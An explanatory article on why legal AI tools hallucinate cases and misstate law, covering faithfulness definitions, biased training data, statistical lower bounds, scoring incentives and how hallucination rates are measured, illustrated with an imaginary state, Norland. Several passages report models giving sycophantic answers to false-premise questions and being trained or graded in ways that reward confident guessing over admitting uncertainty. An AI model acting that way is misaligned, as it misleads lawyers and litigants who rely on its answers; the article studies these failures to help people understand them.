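# Hallucination in legal AI and how biased training data affects faithfulness

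## What do "hallucination", "faithfulness" and "biased data" mean in legal AI?

Generative AI is software that writes new text on request. Lawyers, judges and people who go to court without a lawyer use it to look up the law, summarise case files and draft court papers. A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or that its cited or supplied source does not support. The best-known legal examples are court cases that never took place, but citing a real case for something it does not decide is also a hallucination, as is copying a date wrongly from a client's letter. One common explanation is bias in the data from which these systems learn. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the official advice to judges in England and Wales, lists such biases among the causes. To test this explanation, one needs to know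 which bias is meant and what the answer should have agreed with.

Suppose a lawyer in Norland, an imaginary American state, uploads a letter from her client, a tenant, and asks a chatbot how long the landlord has to return the deposit. The chatbot replies that the client moved out on 13 March and that a Norland landlord has twenty-one days to return a deposit, under *Dunmore v. Castle Estates*, 340 Nor. 511 (2016). It adds that the landlord must list any deductions in writing, under *Harrow v. Pell*, 212 Nor. 88 (2009), and that he owes interest if he pays late.

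The letter gives the date as 3 March. The deadline was twenty-one days until 2022, when the legislature made it thirty. *Dunmore v. Castle Estates* does not exist. Norland landlords do have to list their deductions, but *Harrow v. Pell*, a real case, is about unpaid rent. The remark about interest is true but comes with no authority.

### The software, and a little law

The chatbot runs on a large language model. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a function that takes a text prompt and returns a text response. The model builds the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. It learned those probabilities from its training corpus, a collection of text that for the largest models approaches the size of the internet. It does not look anything up during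 this process. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells its judges that the result is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

Many legal AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a database and then writes its answer from the texts it finds. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If asked what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, its school segregation case, a model without search relies on what it learned in training. That is probably enough for such a famous case but may not be for an obscure one. A RAG system looks the case up in a legal database and adds the record to the model's prompt along with the question. The search may still return a text that resembles the question but does not apply to it, and the model may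 misread a text that does apply.

A jurisdiction is the territory, or the set of courts, within which a body of law applies. A precedent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Precedent*, is an earlier decision on similar facts and law that ordinarily governs a later case unless a party can show that it was wrong or significantly different. Only the holding, the court's answer to the legal question it had to settle, is binding; a judge's passing remarks are not. A holding binds lower courts in the same jurisdiction but is only persuasive elsewhere, and a higher court may later overrule it. A citation identifies where a decision is published and, according to the Georgetown Law Library, consists of a volume number, an abbreviated title and a page number. "340 Nor. 511" therefore refers to page 511 of volume 340 of Norland's reports, where either a different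 case begins or no case does.

### Three things an answer can be faithful to

Dahl and colleagues classify hallucinations by what the answer conflicts with. One kind conflicts with the prompt, including any document the user has supplied. Their legal example is a summary that mischaracterises a judicial opinion, and the wrong moving date in Norland is the same kind of error. Source faithfulness is agreement with the document or instructions the model was given.

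An answer may also lack any basis in the training corpus. Corpus faithfulness is agreement with the training data, whether or not the data are true. Dahl and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels, which should give Voldemort's real name as Tom Marvolo Riddle. The same answer from a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* would be a hallucination, because nothing in its training data supports it. Finally, an answer may conflict with the facts of the world, which in the legal setting means misstating the law. Factuality is agreement with the actual law and facts. Dahl and colleagues measured only factuality, on the ground that lawyers can sometimes tolerate the other failures but never a misstatement of binding law.

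Suppose that everything in the chatbot's corpus about Norland deposits dates from before 2022. The reply then comes apart as follows.

| Statement in the reply | The client's letter | The training corpus | The law and the facts | The authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client left on 13 March | Contradicts it | Has nothing on it | False | None needed |
| The landlord has 21 days | Has nothing on it | Agrees | False since 2022 | Does not exist |
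| *Dunmore* is a 2016 decision | Has nothing on it | Offers no basis | False | Does not exist |
| The landlord must list deductions | Has nothing on it | Agrees | True | Exists, but concerns unpaid rent |
| Late payment carries interest | Has nothing on it | Agrees | True | None given |

The twenty-one days are the awkward entry. The model has reproduced its data correctly, and the statement is false.

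Researchers do not agree on what to call that. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which combines two standards. They add that a summary can be checked against its source alone, while an open question needs a known right answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, divide hallucinations into departures from the user's input and conflicts with real-world facts, which leaves out the training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, leave out real-world facts and count output as hallucinated only if it is inconsistent with the input or the training data. If a model whose data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics,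 when Paris has since held the Games, they call the reply unfactual but not hallucinated. They would classify the twenty-one days the same way.

Bang and colleagues have two reasons for this. Deciding what is true requires an authority outside the model, which people may dispute, and the remedies also differ. Having a model decline to answer when unsure (abstention) reduces invention without adding information, while giving it fresh documents adds information. They are right that training the chatbot to stick more closely to its corpus would never produce the thirty days. But their standard is hard to apply in practice, because outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's corpus contains. They built their test questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models had trained on it. Legal researchers have mostly kept the wider sense of "hallucination" because the tenant's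 lawyer who sues on day twenty-two sues too early, whatever the error is called.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

The sentence about deductions shows why factuality alone is too coarse a measure for law, since it states the right rule but cites the wrong case for it. Magesh and colleagues tested the RAG tools of the main American legal publishers and found that the tools still hallucinated. They scored correctness separately from groundedness. Correctness is whether the answer is factually right and relevant. Groundedness is whether the authority cited for a statement exists, applies and supports it.

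Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, is correct and grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct and misgrounded. "Yes" with no citation is correct and ungrounded. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They count an ungrounded answer as incomplete, because it leaves out something the lawyer needs but asserts nothing false. By these definitions, the Norland sentence about deductions is a hallucination and the sentence about interest is not. But they score whole answers, and a single false statement makes an answer incorrect, so the whole reply counts as a hallucination.

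Computer scientists use "grounded" differently, which matters when reading a vendor's figures. They call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents the system supplied, even if those were the wrong documents. If the search returns a deposit case from a neighboring state and the model reports it accurately, the answer is grounded by the engineer's definition but misgrounded by the lawyer's.

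The looser usage can make a product look more reliable than it is. The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues reply that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents, a standard that a tool could meet by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. In one test, the LexisNexis tool set out the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But *Reynolds* describes the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A reader who checked only that *Reynolds* existed and was still good law would have missed the error.

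Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, define warrant as a relation among a claim, an authority and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports it, applies in that context, is current on that date, and has the rank the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion or an agency's web page may support a claim word for word without being law.

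In Taranukhin and Shwartz's worked example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have thirty days to appeal. A federal rule does give thirty days in ordinary civil cases, so an answer that cites it passes checks that the rule exists and is on topic. But the next provision gives sixty days when a federal agency is a party, so the thirty-day rule is wrong for this person even though it is real, current and quoted correctly. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the sample answers in their pilot by hand, so the paper proposes a way to score answers but gives no evidence of how often real tools fail in this way.

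More detailed lists of errors vary with the legal system. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies five types from American court filings: a case that does not exist, a case name that does not match the citation, a wrong page, a misquotation, and a real case that does not support the point. *Dunmore* is an example of the first type and *Harrow* of the last. Where codes matter more than precedents, errors take other forms. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, includes inventing an "Article 1300" in a civil code of 1,260 articles and using a local regulation to override a superior statute. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) adds citing a repealed version of a provision, applying rules from the wrong legal system, and incoherent chains of reasoning.

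Competent lawyers disagree about what the law is, a difficulty peculiar to law that none of these lists removes. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) compared machine-written paragraphs of legal analysis with the originals in court documents, and proposed the neutral word "gap" for any difference between the two. Not every gap is an error. For example, the original may cite three cases in a row for one point while the machine discusses each in turn, and both versions can be acceptable. Taranukhin and Shwartz make a related allowance for advocacy. An argument that the law should change can have warrant even if it loses, provided that the text presents it as an argument, states current law accurately and discloses the authority against it. Presenting that argument as settled law would be a hallucination.

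### Biased data and wrong data

A database can contain false documents. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed cases invented by ChatGPT. The judge attached one of the fake cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the published opinion as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both initially included the full text of the fake case and added links from it to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image of it. This was an error in the data that could be fixed by identifying the false document and removing it.

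Bias is harder to remove, because every document in a biased collection may be accurate. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns of "errors and biases" together, and "bias" refers to at least three different things.

Coverage skew means unequal amounts of training text on different courts, places, periods or cases. For example, according to the same guidance for English judges, chatbots often base their view of the law heavily on American and historic material. Dahl and colleagues worried that models might be more accurate on California law than on Wyoming law and pass on "a falsely homogeneous sense of the legal landscape", and their tests found better results for more prominent courts. Norland's twenty-one days are an example of skew over time. Each page in the corpus was correct when written, but the corpus has no pages from after 2022. Deleting the old pages would not supply the new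 rule, and would destroy the record of the earlier law, which a lawyer working on a 2019 tenancy might need.

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data that often predicts an answer without determining it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, give the example of surnames and nationality. Many people whose surnames end in "-kov" were born in Russia, but a particular one may have been born in Leeds. To isolate the effect, they wrote profiles of 20,000 imaginary people and set the strength of the pattern with a number, ρ, between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person's surname determines an attribute such as city of birth; otherwise the attribute is drawn at random from all the possible values. At ρ = 0 the surname carries no information about the attribute, and at ρ = 1 it fully determines it. The profiles contain no mistakes at any setting, because the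 people are imaginary and have no other facts to contradict. In a legal setting, one judge might have written most of Norland's housing decisions, and a model might then credit that judge with a decision a colleague wrote.

Social bias is a learned association between a group, such as a sex, religion or class, and a trait or behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the belief that boys are better than girls at mathematics. They call a text pro-stereotype if the people in it fit the association, anti-stereotype if they reverse it, and non-stereotype if they don't differ in the relevant trait or group, as when both are girls. When a model summarises a case file, it may attribute an act to the person the stereotype suggests. If the Norland letter recorded that the landlord, a wealthy man, had broken a window, and the summary blamed the tenant, who was poor, social bias could be the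 cause, but models also mix people up for reasons unrelated to class.

The categories overlap. The link between surname and nationality, for example, is both a correlation in the data and an association about a group of people. But each category calls for different evidence. Counting documents can reveal coverage skew. Finding a spurious correlation requires comparing how often a pattern holds with how strongly the model relies on it. The cleanest test for social bias is to change the people in a text, leave the rest alone, and check whether the errors change.

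### When fidelity misstates the law

Dahl and colleagues conclude from their typology that a system cannot always reduce every kind of hallucination at once, and much of the argument about bias depends on this point. If the prompt is wrong about the law, a response cannot be faithful to both. Had the Norland lawyer asked for a demand letter "based on the twenty-one-day deadline", the model would have had to contradict either her or the statute. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the choice may depend on who is asking. People without a lawyer probably need the correction, while an experienced lawyer might prefer a model that follows instructions, since she is better placed to notice a wrong assumption.

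A user's question can conflict with the documents a tool retrieves, as can happen with a false-premise question, which assumes something untrue. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, the LexisNexis tool was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge, as Wilgarten's work. The answer followed the question's false premise and contradicted the retrieved document.

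A model can also be faithful to a biased training corpus and still misstate the law. One that reproduced its training data perfectly would give every Norland lawyer the old twenty-one-day deadline and be wrong each time. A RAG system that found the 2022 amendment could correct this if the model followed the amendment over its training data. Magesh and colleagues doubt that it always will, because a model trained on far more text about a general rule than about the special rule that displaces it may apply the general rule despite the retrieved document. If the search returned the old statute, the source and the corpus would agree, and both would be out of date.

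Biased data can also make a model unfaithful to its own training data. For example, the profile of one of Wang and colleagues' imaginary people may give a birthplace that differs from the one usually paired with that surname. If a model trained on that profile answers with the usual birthplace, it contradicts the data. This error differs from the twenty-one-day deadline, which the model repeated from its training text. Newer text would correct the deadline, but the birthplace error needs a different repair because the right birthplace was already in the data.

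When a source is prejudiced, however, the faithful answer can be the one with offensive content. Imagine a Norland judgment of 1911 in which the judge disbelieves a witness because she is a woman. An accurate summary has to report this reason. If a model omitted it, or replaced it with a remark about gaps in her evidence, the summary would be more palatable, but it would be a hallucination and would hide what a lawyer attacking the precedent needs to find. But the summary must not present the reason as valid. It can include "the judge rejected her evidence because she was a woman", which is true of the judgment, but not "her evidence was unreliable because she was a woman", which is false. A test for bias that searched only for offensive content could mark down both sentences.

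## Why do language models invent cases and misstate the law?

A language model can invent a case even if every document in its training corpus is accurate and the corpus covers all courts evenly. The Norland chatbot, for example, made up the citation "*Dunmore v. Castle Estates*, 340 Nor. 511 (2016)". The corpus contains thousands of Norland citations in this form, and a model learns the form as reliably as it learns spelling. But the names and numbers in a citation follow no such pattern. A case begins on page 511 only because the opinions before it filled 510 pages, and nobody can work that out from the parties' names.

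Once the model has written "340 Nor.", it still has to produce a next token. In ordinary legal text, a page number comes next because the writer looked it up, but the text does not record that search. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training data contain no such retractions. A model that has not retained the right page number therefore spreads its probability over many page numbers and produces one of them. The result looks like a real citation because a reader can check only its form without opening the volume.

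Always choosing the most likely token does not solve this, because the most likely of a thousand page numbers may have a probability of only one per cent. Dahl and colleagues describe a setting, called temperature, that controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model gives its most likely response. Higher settings make less likely responses more common, which can increase hallucination. They ran most of their tests at zero, and the models still misstated the law.

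The basic difficulty is that a language model learns what legal text is like, and legal text is full of details that no pattern predicts. Writing one token at a time is not the root of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it matters no more, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for successive tokens that produce the same text. Limits on computation may still play a part, since a model can begin a plausible sentence that has no true ending.

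### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that errors of this kind have a minimum rate under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. It covers only arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the world does not change, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

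The model must also be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up in real text about that often, on average. Under these conditions, the model's hallucination rate is at least roughly equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

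The reason comes from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Removing a random citation from the corpus leaves no other copy if it appeared only once, so the share of such citations estimates how often the next citation from the same source will be new. About the same share of a calibrated model's output will be citations that are not in its corpus, and nearly all of them will be false because the model cannot distinguish the real ones from the rest. The model could avoid this by repeating only citations from its corpus, but its probabilities would then no longer match real text, in which new cases keep appearing.

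Suppose that a corpus of national case law contains 100 million citations, counting repeats. Eighty million are to leading cases that appear many times, and 20 million are to cases that appear once. The singleton rate, *s*, is then 20%. Suppose also that a case could begin at any of 500,000 places (500 volumes of 1,000 pages), so that the question of where to find it has *E* = 499,999 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

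error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. Here the second term is negligible and the third is about 1.5 percentage points. If users ask about cases as often as the corpus cites them, a perfectly calibrated base model gives a wrong citation at least 18.5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the minimum is close to what is achievable.

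Spreading the citations in this corpus more evenly across cases would increase errors, because repetition is what helps a model get a citation right. If each of the 100 million citations were to a different case, coverage would be perfectly equal, but the singleton rate would be 100% and the model would get nearly every citation wrong.

The theorem is a special case of a broader result about errors. Any model that writes statements can also sort them into valid and invalid, by accepting those it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues consider a test of this sorting in which half the statements are real text and half are random errors. They proved that a calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. The factor is two because, if there are *E* possible errors and the threshold is 1/*E*, each false statement the model accepts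 makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*. A model that can only guess at random whether obscure citations are valid, and so sorts half of them wrongly, will get almost all of them wrong when it writes.

### How far the theorem explains fake cases

Kalai and Vempala doubted that their theorem accounts for invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a book or article usually appears in many places. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, which would leave no statistical need to invent them. Yet models have been notorious for doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the fault may lie in the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

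A model can fail in this way even when its data is good. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it repeatedly answered "2" or "3". The model receives text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes it hard to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, reliably gives the correct answer, one.

Both explanations probably apply to law. Leading cases recur as often as the names of capital cities, which models rarely get wrong, but a trial court's order in a small deposit dispute may never be cited. The 20% in the example is invented, and outsiders cannot calculate the real figure for a commercial model whose training data they cannot see. The theorem is a weaker explanation for misstatements of well-known rules. If hundreds of web pages give an appeal deadline, a model that gets it wrong is more likely to have stored it badly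 or applied the wrong rule than to have been trained without it.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also too strong for law. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) drops this assumption and defines a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. A model that generates statements from the frontier produces both truths and falsehoods, and the ratio depends on how plausible those statements are. If each has an even chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.

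A model may also have partial knowledge of Norland citations. If it has learned that decisions from 2016 fill volumes 338 to 341, the possible citations for a 2016 case fall from 500,000 to 4,000. A guess will still be wrong 3,999 times out of 4,000, but it will be in a volume from the right year. Partial knowledge makes a fake citation more convincing but hardly more likely to be right. The odds can be much better for a legal rule, because a model that has seen many similar statutes may guess an unseen deadline correctly.

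The bound also depends on assumptions about equal probabilities. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without one of them, the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala also define a fact as anything their error-free source of documents might state, which makes corpus faithfulness and factuality the same thing. Norland's old twenty-one-day deadline would count as a fact under this definition, so the theorem covers invented statements but not the faithful repetition of outdated law.

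In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship directly. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of statements that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay so far below 100% without violating the lower bound.

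They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, for both the simple models and larger language models. This made the models overconfident about the repeated facts and cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. In these experiments, making the training data less even reduced hallucination. A legal model trained this way might invent less because it cited familiar cases more often, which would not help a lawyer who needed an obscure one.

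### Escaping the bound by declining or looking things up

Dahl and colleagues cited the theorem to show that language models must hallucinate at least sometimes, although Kalai and Vempala had warned against taking it as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Training after the base stage can reduce hallucination but make a model less well calibrated, which weakens the bound. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this further training and less so afterwards.

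A model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary of their work, *Why language models hallucinate*, accordingly states that hallucinations are not inevitable. But *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can trivially avoid false answers by abstaining on every question, so the trade-off is with the range of questions it can be guaranteed to answer. A legal assistant that discussed only the hundred most famous cases might be very reliable, but it would be too limited for most lawyers.

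Looking up citations in a database weakens the bound in another way, because the model no longer has to produce them from memory. Kalai and Vempala think their result justifies consulting a database, even one that contains nothing beyond the training data. The search can still fail, and the model must then either guess or decline to answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a filing deadline. Its expected score is 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so a model that developers had tuned to do well on such tests would guess.

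If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the expected score of the same guess is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so it is better to abstain and score zero. With a penalty of *L*, guessing beats abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. A missed deadline can lose a client the whole case, so a lawyer would presumably want a high threshold. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess is worth making.

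Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only some. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors.

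A 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues tests how a safeguard against errors affects a model's score when it is graded on accuracy. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. With this check, Google's Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors, but its share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, so it would have dropped in a ranking by accuracy. When each error lost one point, the check raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. Kalai and colleagues also ran the models without the check, after telling them how they would be scored. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question. The experiment shows that accuracy scores can steer a developer away from a useful safeguard, but not that any developer has rejected one for this reason.

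The same pressure can arise within training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some of a model's responses and adjust it to produce more like them. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, an honest "I don't know" is never rewarded. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses models that were trained this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and afterwards hallucinated more when using software tools. According to the paper, the training taught them to produce a number whatever the question. It also cites work in which models that reasoned for longer became worse at declining to answer, because they used the extra text to make up missing context. If a tenant asked a legal question but forgot to mention which state she lived in, such a model might make one up.

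### Familiar names

Language models do decline some questions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, does this. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. The invented name "Michael Batkin" does not, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

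This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the fact in question is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named a famous paper by other people. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall his work. The same error could occur with legal questions. If a lawyer asks for a famous judge's decision on tenants' deposits, the judge's name may be enough to trigger an answer whether or not such a decision exists. Applying the finding to law is an extrapolation, since the examples come from sport and science and from a single older model.

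Models also vary widely in how readily they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. The names had the usual two-word Latin form, much as a fake citation has the form of a real one. GPT-5-nano treated 0.5% of them as real species, while Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, treated 92% as real. These results show that a plausible name does not always lead a model to invent an answer, but the test recorded only the answers, so it cannot show whether the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku was involved.

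### Deference to the user

The false information in the LexisNexis tool's answer about the non-existent Judge Wilgarten came from the user's question, so a familiar name cannot explain that answer. Suppose the Norland lawyer asks what year the state supreme court overruled *Harrow v. Pell*, which is still good law. A model should reply that the court has not overruled it, but may instead reply "2014".

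Next-token prediction already pushes a model toward answering questions that rest on a false premise. People mostly ask when a court overruled a case if the court did overrule it, so in the training text a year usually follows such a question. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion, but a model that simply continues the text will supply names.

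Later training can strengthen a model's tendency to accept what the user says. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's responses, then adjust the model towards the ones the raters prefer. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, this makes models more helpful but also induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. In law, a rater who does not know *Harrow* may prefer a reply that gives a year to one that disputes the question. A test in which every question has a valid premise also rewards agreement, since a model never gains a point by objecting. Accepting what the user says is usually right, too, because the tenant's lawyer knows better than the chatbot who her client is.

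Dahl and colleagues found that the models they tested often accepted mistaken legal premises. The guide for life scientists warns that sycophancy is most dangerous when users want criticism, because the model tends to confirm the interpretation they have just put forward. A lawyer faces this risk when she asks whether a precedent supports her argument. If she has misread the case, the model may repeat her misreading and add a citation.

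### Bias as one cause among several

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination into data, training and answer generation, and lists biased data in the first group. Kalai and Vempala's theorem, however, assumes data without errors, and even a corpus that cited every case exactly once, and so favored none, would make invented citations likely. Bias is therefore not necessary for hallucination, but it may add to the errors that would occur without it.

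## How is a hallucination rate measured?

To find out whether biased data adds to these errors, researchers need a hallucination rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. They have to decide what counts as an error, who or what will detect it, and what to divide by. Each choice can change the rate severalfold, even when the model's answers stay the same.

### Comparing answers with a record

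The simplest method uses questions whose answers are already in a database. Dahl and colleagues drew random samples of 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts. From existing databases they took facts about each case, such as who wrote the opinion and whether it affirmed or reversed the lower court. They then compared the model's answer, *r*, with the recorded answer, *r\**, for each of *N* questions. Their estimate of the hallucination rate is

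π̂ = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*r* ≠ *r\**]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. If 300 of 1,000 answers differ from the record, the rate is 30%.

This works on a large scale (Dahl and colleagues ran more than 800,000 queries), but the meaning of an error rate depends on the question. Random guessing would get "affirmed or reversed?" wrong half the time, so a 50% error rate on that question is no better than chance. The same rate on "who wrote the opinion?" would be much better than chance. When Dahl and colleagues asked whether a case existed, they used only real cases in the main test, so a model that always answered yes would have had a perfect score. In a separate test with invented cases, the models did tend to answer yes.

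The method cannot test anything that nobody has tabulated, such as what a case holds. Dahl and colleagues expected that tools connected to a legal database would soon look up the answers to the tabulated questions. Such tools might then have a low hallucination rate on those questions but still make errors on harder ones.

### Asking the same question twice

For holdings and other matters not recorded in tables, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Suppose a model's first answer is that *Harrow v. Pell* lets a landlord evict a tenant over one month's unpaid rent, and its second is that the case forbids this. At least one answer must be false, which a checker can tell without reading the case. They used GPT-4 to compare the pairs and flag contradictions, and it was about as reliable as people at this task when checked against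 human labels.

The share of contradictory pairs is only a lower bound, because a model that makes the same mistake twice does not contradict itself. An error that comes from skewed training data is likely to be stable. The Norland chatbot, for example, would give "twenty-one days" every time. Asking twice therefore catches guesses better than learned errors, which is a serious gap for anyone studying bias.

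The bound is also loose, because a contradiction shows only that at least one of two answers is false. If 40 of 100 pairs are contradictory, that guarantees only 40 false answers out of 200. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the models' statements of holdings by hand against Westlaw. These statements had been labeled using this kind of comparison, and the researchers could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

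### Expert coding

Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand. They publicly registered 202 legal questions before the test, which prevented them from choosing questions they knew the tools would fail. Coders judged each response for correctness and groundedness and labelled it accurate, hallucinated or incomplete, counting refusals as incomplete.

This catches errors that a database comparison would miss, such as a real case cited for the opposite of its holding. But it is slow, and it depends on the coder's judgement. To test that, a fourth coder who had seen only the written instructions relabelled 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 41 of them, or 85.4%. With three labels, some of that agreement would occur by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

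κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of a little over a third. That is good for a task of this difficulty, though disagreement on seven answers in 48 is a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points between products.

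Labelling whole answers also penalises long ones, because they have more room for a false statement. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, twice the length of those from Ask Practical Law AI, another product from the same company.

### Checking each claim

Splitting answers into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, deals with the problem of length. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests eight RAG systems on 317 questions, written with the help of GPT-4, about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. An AI checker extracts the claims from each answer and compares them with a reference answer approved by a legal expert and with the passages the system retrieved. A claim counts as hallucinated if neither supports it.

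This yields several rates. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. The two can be far apart. If an answer contains 18 claims, each with a 1.5% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 0.24

or about 24%. One of the eight systems, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, came close to this on the GDPR questions. According to Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, it made 17.9 claims per answer on average, with a claim-level rate of 1.5% and an answer-level rate of 20.1%. The answer-level rate is below 24% partly because the errors clustered: the 30 affected answers contained 51 hallucinated claims between them. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.5% and a critic could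 truthfully quote the 20.1%. A lawyer who means to rely on a whole answer needs the second figure.

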